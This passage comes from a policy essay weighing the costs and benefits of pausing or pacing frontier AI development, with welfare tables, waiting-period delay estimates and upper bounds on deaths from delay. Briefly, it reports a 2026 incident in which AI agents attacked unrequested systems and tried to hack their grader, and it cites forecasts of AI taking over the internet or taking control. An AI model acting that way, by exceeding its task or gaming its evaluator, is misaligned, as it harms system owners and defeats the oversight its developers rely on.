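| As much as the doubling before | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| Half as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4 percent |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2 percent |

In the last two rows, welfare has a ceiling even if consumption grows without limit. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much welfare as the one before, infinite consumption is only a sixth better than life today, and nobody should accept more than a 14 percent chance of extinction to get it. Under these assumptions, the value of output to people would be limited even if the growth models that predict infinite output were right.

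Economists disagree about which row is most accurate, but many estimates lie near the middle row or between it and the first. As Bostrom notes, Jones's model allows much greater risk if AI also lowers mortality, because extra years of life do not become less valuable the way extra cars do. The case for accepting large risks is therefore mainly medical, and the obstacles to turning capability into benefit are greatest in medicine.

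### When limits shrink the dangers too

The benefits that restricting AI development would forgo and the harms it would prevent both depend on how much better the next models would be. Forbidding models barely better than today's would forgo few cures and prevent few disasters, while forbidding vastly better ones would forgo far more cures and prevent far more disasters. People who expect AI to stall may think that restriction would forgo nothing, and people who expect a transformation may think that it would forgo everything, but both overlook that the dangers also depend on how much AI improves.

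Suppose a new generation of models would bring benefits worth 10 and expected harm worth 4. If the models turn out to be twice as powerful and both figures double, the benefits exceed the harm by 12 instead of 6. The decision matters more, but the better choice is the same. Evidence about scaling laws, data and compute can show how much is at stake in a restriction, but it can't by itself show whether the restriction is wise.

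The symmetry fails if harm and benefit need different levels of capability. An AI could take over the internet long before it could cure Alzheimer's disease. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

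If AI becomes capable of serious harm before it can provide cures and better defences, the worst place to stop is between those two levels of capability. People would then face the danger without the benefits that stronger AI might provide. Bostrom similarly argues that a pause prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing AI. A restriction that stops development before AI reaches the dangerous level avoids this problem, provided that developers have not already passed that level.

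Much useful work, such as designing molecules or answering patients' questions, may need far less ability than taking control from humans would. If so, limiting only the most capable systems would prevent the gravest danger and keep most of the benefits.

Slow institutions, like Jones's weak links, delay AI's benefits more than its harms. Unlike technical limits, this strengthens the case for restriction. These institutions are also slow to put defences in place, and Kapoor and colleagues would rather speed up the defences than hold back the models.

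Safety research is the main reason to think that a delay can reduce danger without giving up an equal share of the benefits. Most of the benefits will still be available after a year's wait, and if researchers use the year well, the risk will be lower. Amodei argues that the odds of a bad outcome are not fixed, because they depend on how developers train and test their models. If safety work in fact achieves little, a delay postpones both the benefits and the danger without improving the odds.

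### Waiting periods, loss limits and a pause

In 2026 the debate turned from whether to stop AI development to how fast it should go. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing the speed of development, going faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't. Leicht considers a full pause a blunder, because AI progress might later resume under worse conditions.

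Amodei explained in September why he had changed his mind about slowing down. Models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so he compares slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Bostrom's advice to pause when there is a real system to test.

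The November essay proposes legislation, and Lifland (2026) quotes its main points in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Governments could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could extend the wait.

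Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has modelled the effects. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how long such a waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI).

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
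|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

The total delay can exceed the waiting period because successive models each have to wait. It stays fairly short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is a little too low. All these figures are very uncertain, and because they come from the same model, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

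If they are roughly right, the waiting period would give up only a few months of benefits, but it would also gain much less time than the year or two Amodei hoped for. Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says the new plan amounts to slowing to 85.

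Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Reinforcement learning could continue, so users would still get better models, but the limit might not prevent much. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

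A company could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured loss is infinite and it passes any rule that sets a minimum loss. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan also thinks loss would need to be combined with other measures, though he calls it an excellent research tool.

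The AI Futures Project itself wants much more. Lifland writes that governments should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China refused, he writes, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. He thinks the slowdown needs to last many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, has also called for a pause and thinks AI could take control within 6 to 12 months.

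In Bostrom's formula, the best delay was 2.6 years with a risk of 20 percent that halves every year. With a risk of 50 percent that falls by only a tenth each year, it is 9.4 years, even though the benefit is still a life of 1,400 years. Someone can therefore expect benefits this large from AI and still favour a long slowdown. The two sides disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is and how quickly safety research can reduce the risk.

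### The case against the proposals

In his essays, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If some countries paused while others carried on, humanity would lose fewer of the benefits than if every country paused, since a cure discovered in one country works in the rest. But it would also avoid less of the danger, and the countries that paused would lose influence over how others used AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. That would reduce the problem but not remove it, since Chinese companies also do their own research.

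David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Other sceptics had said similar things earlier in the year. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's earlier call for a slowdown came days after the company confidentially filed to go public.

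The companies' motives do not affect how many deaths a delay would cause or prevent. But if the rules kept out smaller competitors, people might pay more for AI for many years, which could harm them more than a delay of a few months. A company with billions in revenue can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a small one can. A rule that applies only to the most capable models reduces this problem, because few small companies can train such models.

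R Street's writers, who opposed even a six-month pause, conceded that many advances would take years to reach the public anyway. A pause could still delay those advances, because a long process that starts six months late usually finishes late too, unless it has a backlog.

### What a 90-day delay could cost

Deaths give a rough upper limit on the human cost of a delay. Suppose that:

- AI would eventually prevent every death, whatever the cause;
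- the treatments would reach everybody in the world on the day AI became capable of finding them;
- the rule would delay that day by exactly 90 days, in every country;
- the delay would not save anybody from an accident, an attack or any other harm caused by AI.

At 170,000 deaths a day, a 90-day delay would lead to about 15.3 million deaths. This is the most deaths the delay could cause unless the daily number rose. The estimate excludes poverty and nonfatal illness.

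The true figure is almost certainly much lower, because all the assumptions are extreme. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, and backlogs in trials and hospitals absorbed half of the delay, a three-month delay would lead to about 3.8 million deaths. If AI could prevent a tenth of deaths, with the same backlogs, the number would be about 770,000. These shares are only illustrations, but opponents of delay have a serious point, because a three-month delay would lead to many deaths even if AI's medical benefits were modest.

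A 90-day waiting period could delay superintelligence by more than 90 days, however. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, which raises the upper limit to 21.4 million.

If a delay leads to the same 15.3 million deaths, it loses 0.19 percent of the 8.2 billion people now alive. On average, it would still save more of them than it loses if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.19 percentage points.

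| Delay | Upper limit on deaths | Fall in extinction risk that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.4 million | 0.03 percentage points |
| 90 days | 15.3 million | 0.19 percentage points |
| 126 days | 21.4 million | 0.26 percentage points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| 5 years | 310 million | 3.8 percentage points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 percentage points |

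The last column presents the strongest possible case against delay, since it assumes that AI would end death and gives no weight to future generations. If the benefits were smaller, a smaller reduction in risk would justify a delay. For example, if AI would add ten years to each life instead of abolishing ageing, a person who died during the delay would lose about 10 years, while a person killed by AI would lose about 50. A 90-day delay would then have to reduce the risk by only about 0.04 percentage points.

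For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, a 90-day delay is worthwhile even under worst-case assumptions if it removes a fiftieth of that risk. A five-year pause would have to remove more than a third of it. For someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent, even eliminating the risk would not justify a 90-day delay under those assumptions. Nobody has measured how much three months of safety research reduces the risk, and the people who propose waiting periods have not published an estimate of that reduction.
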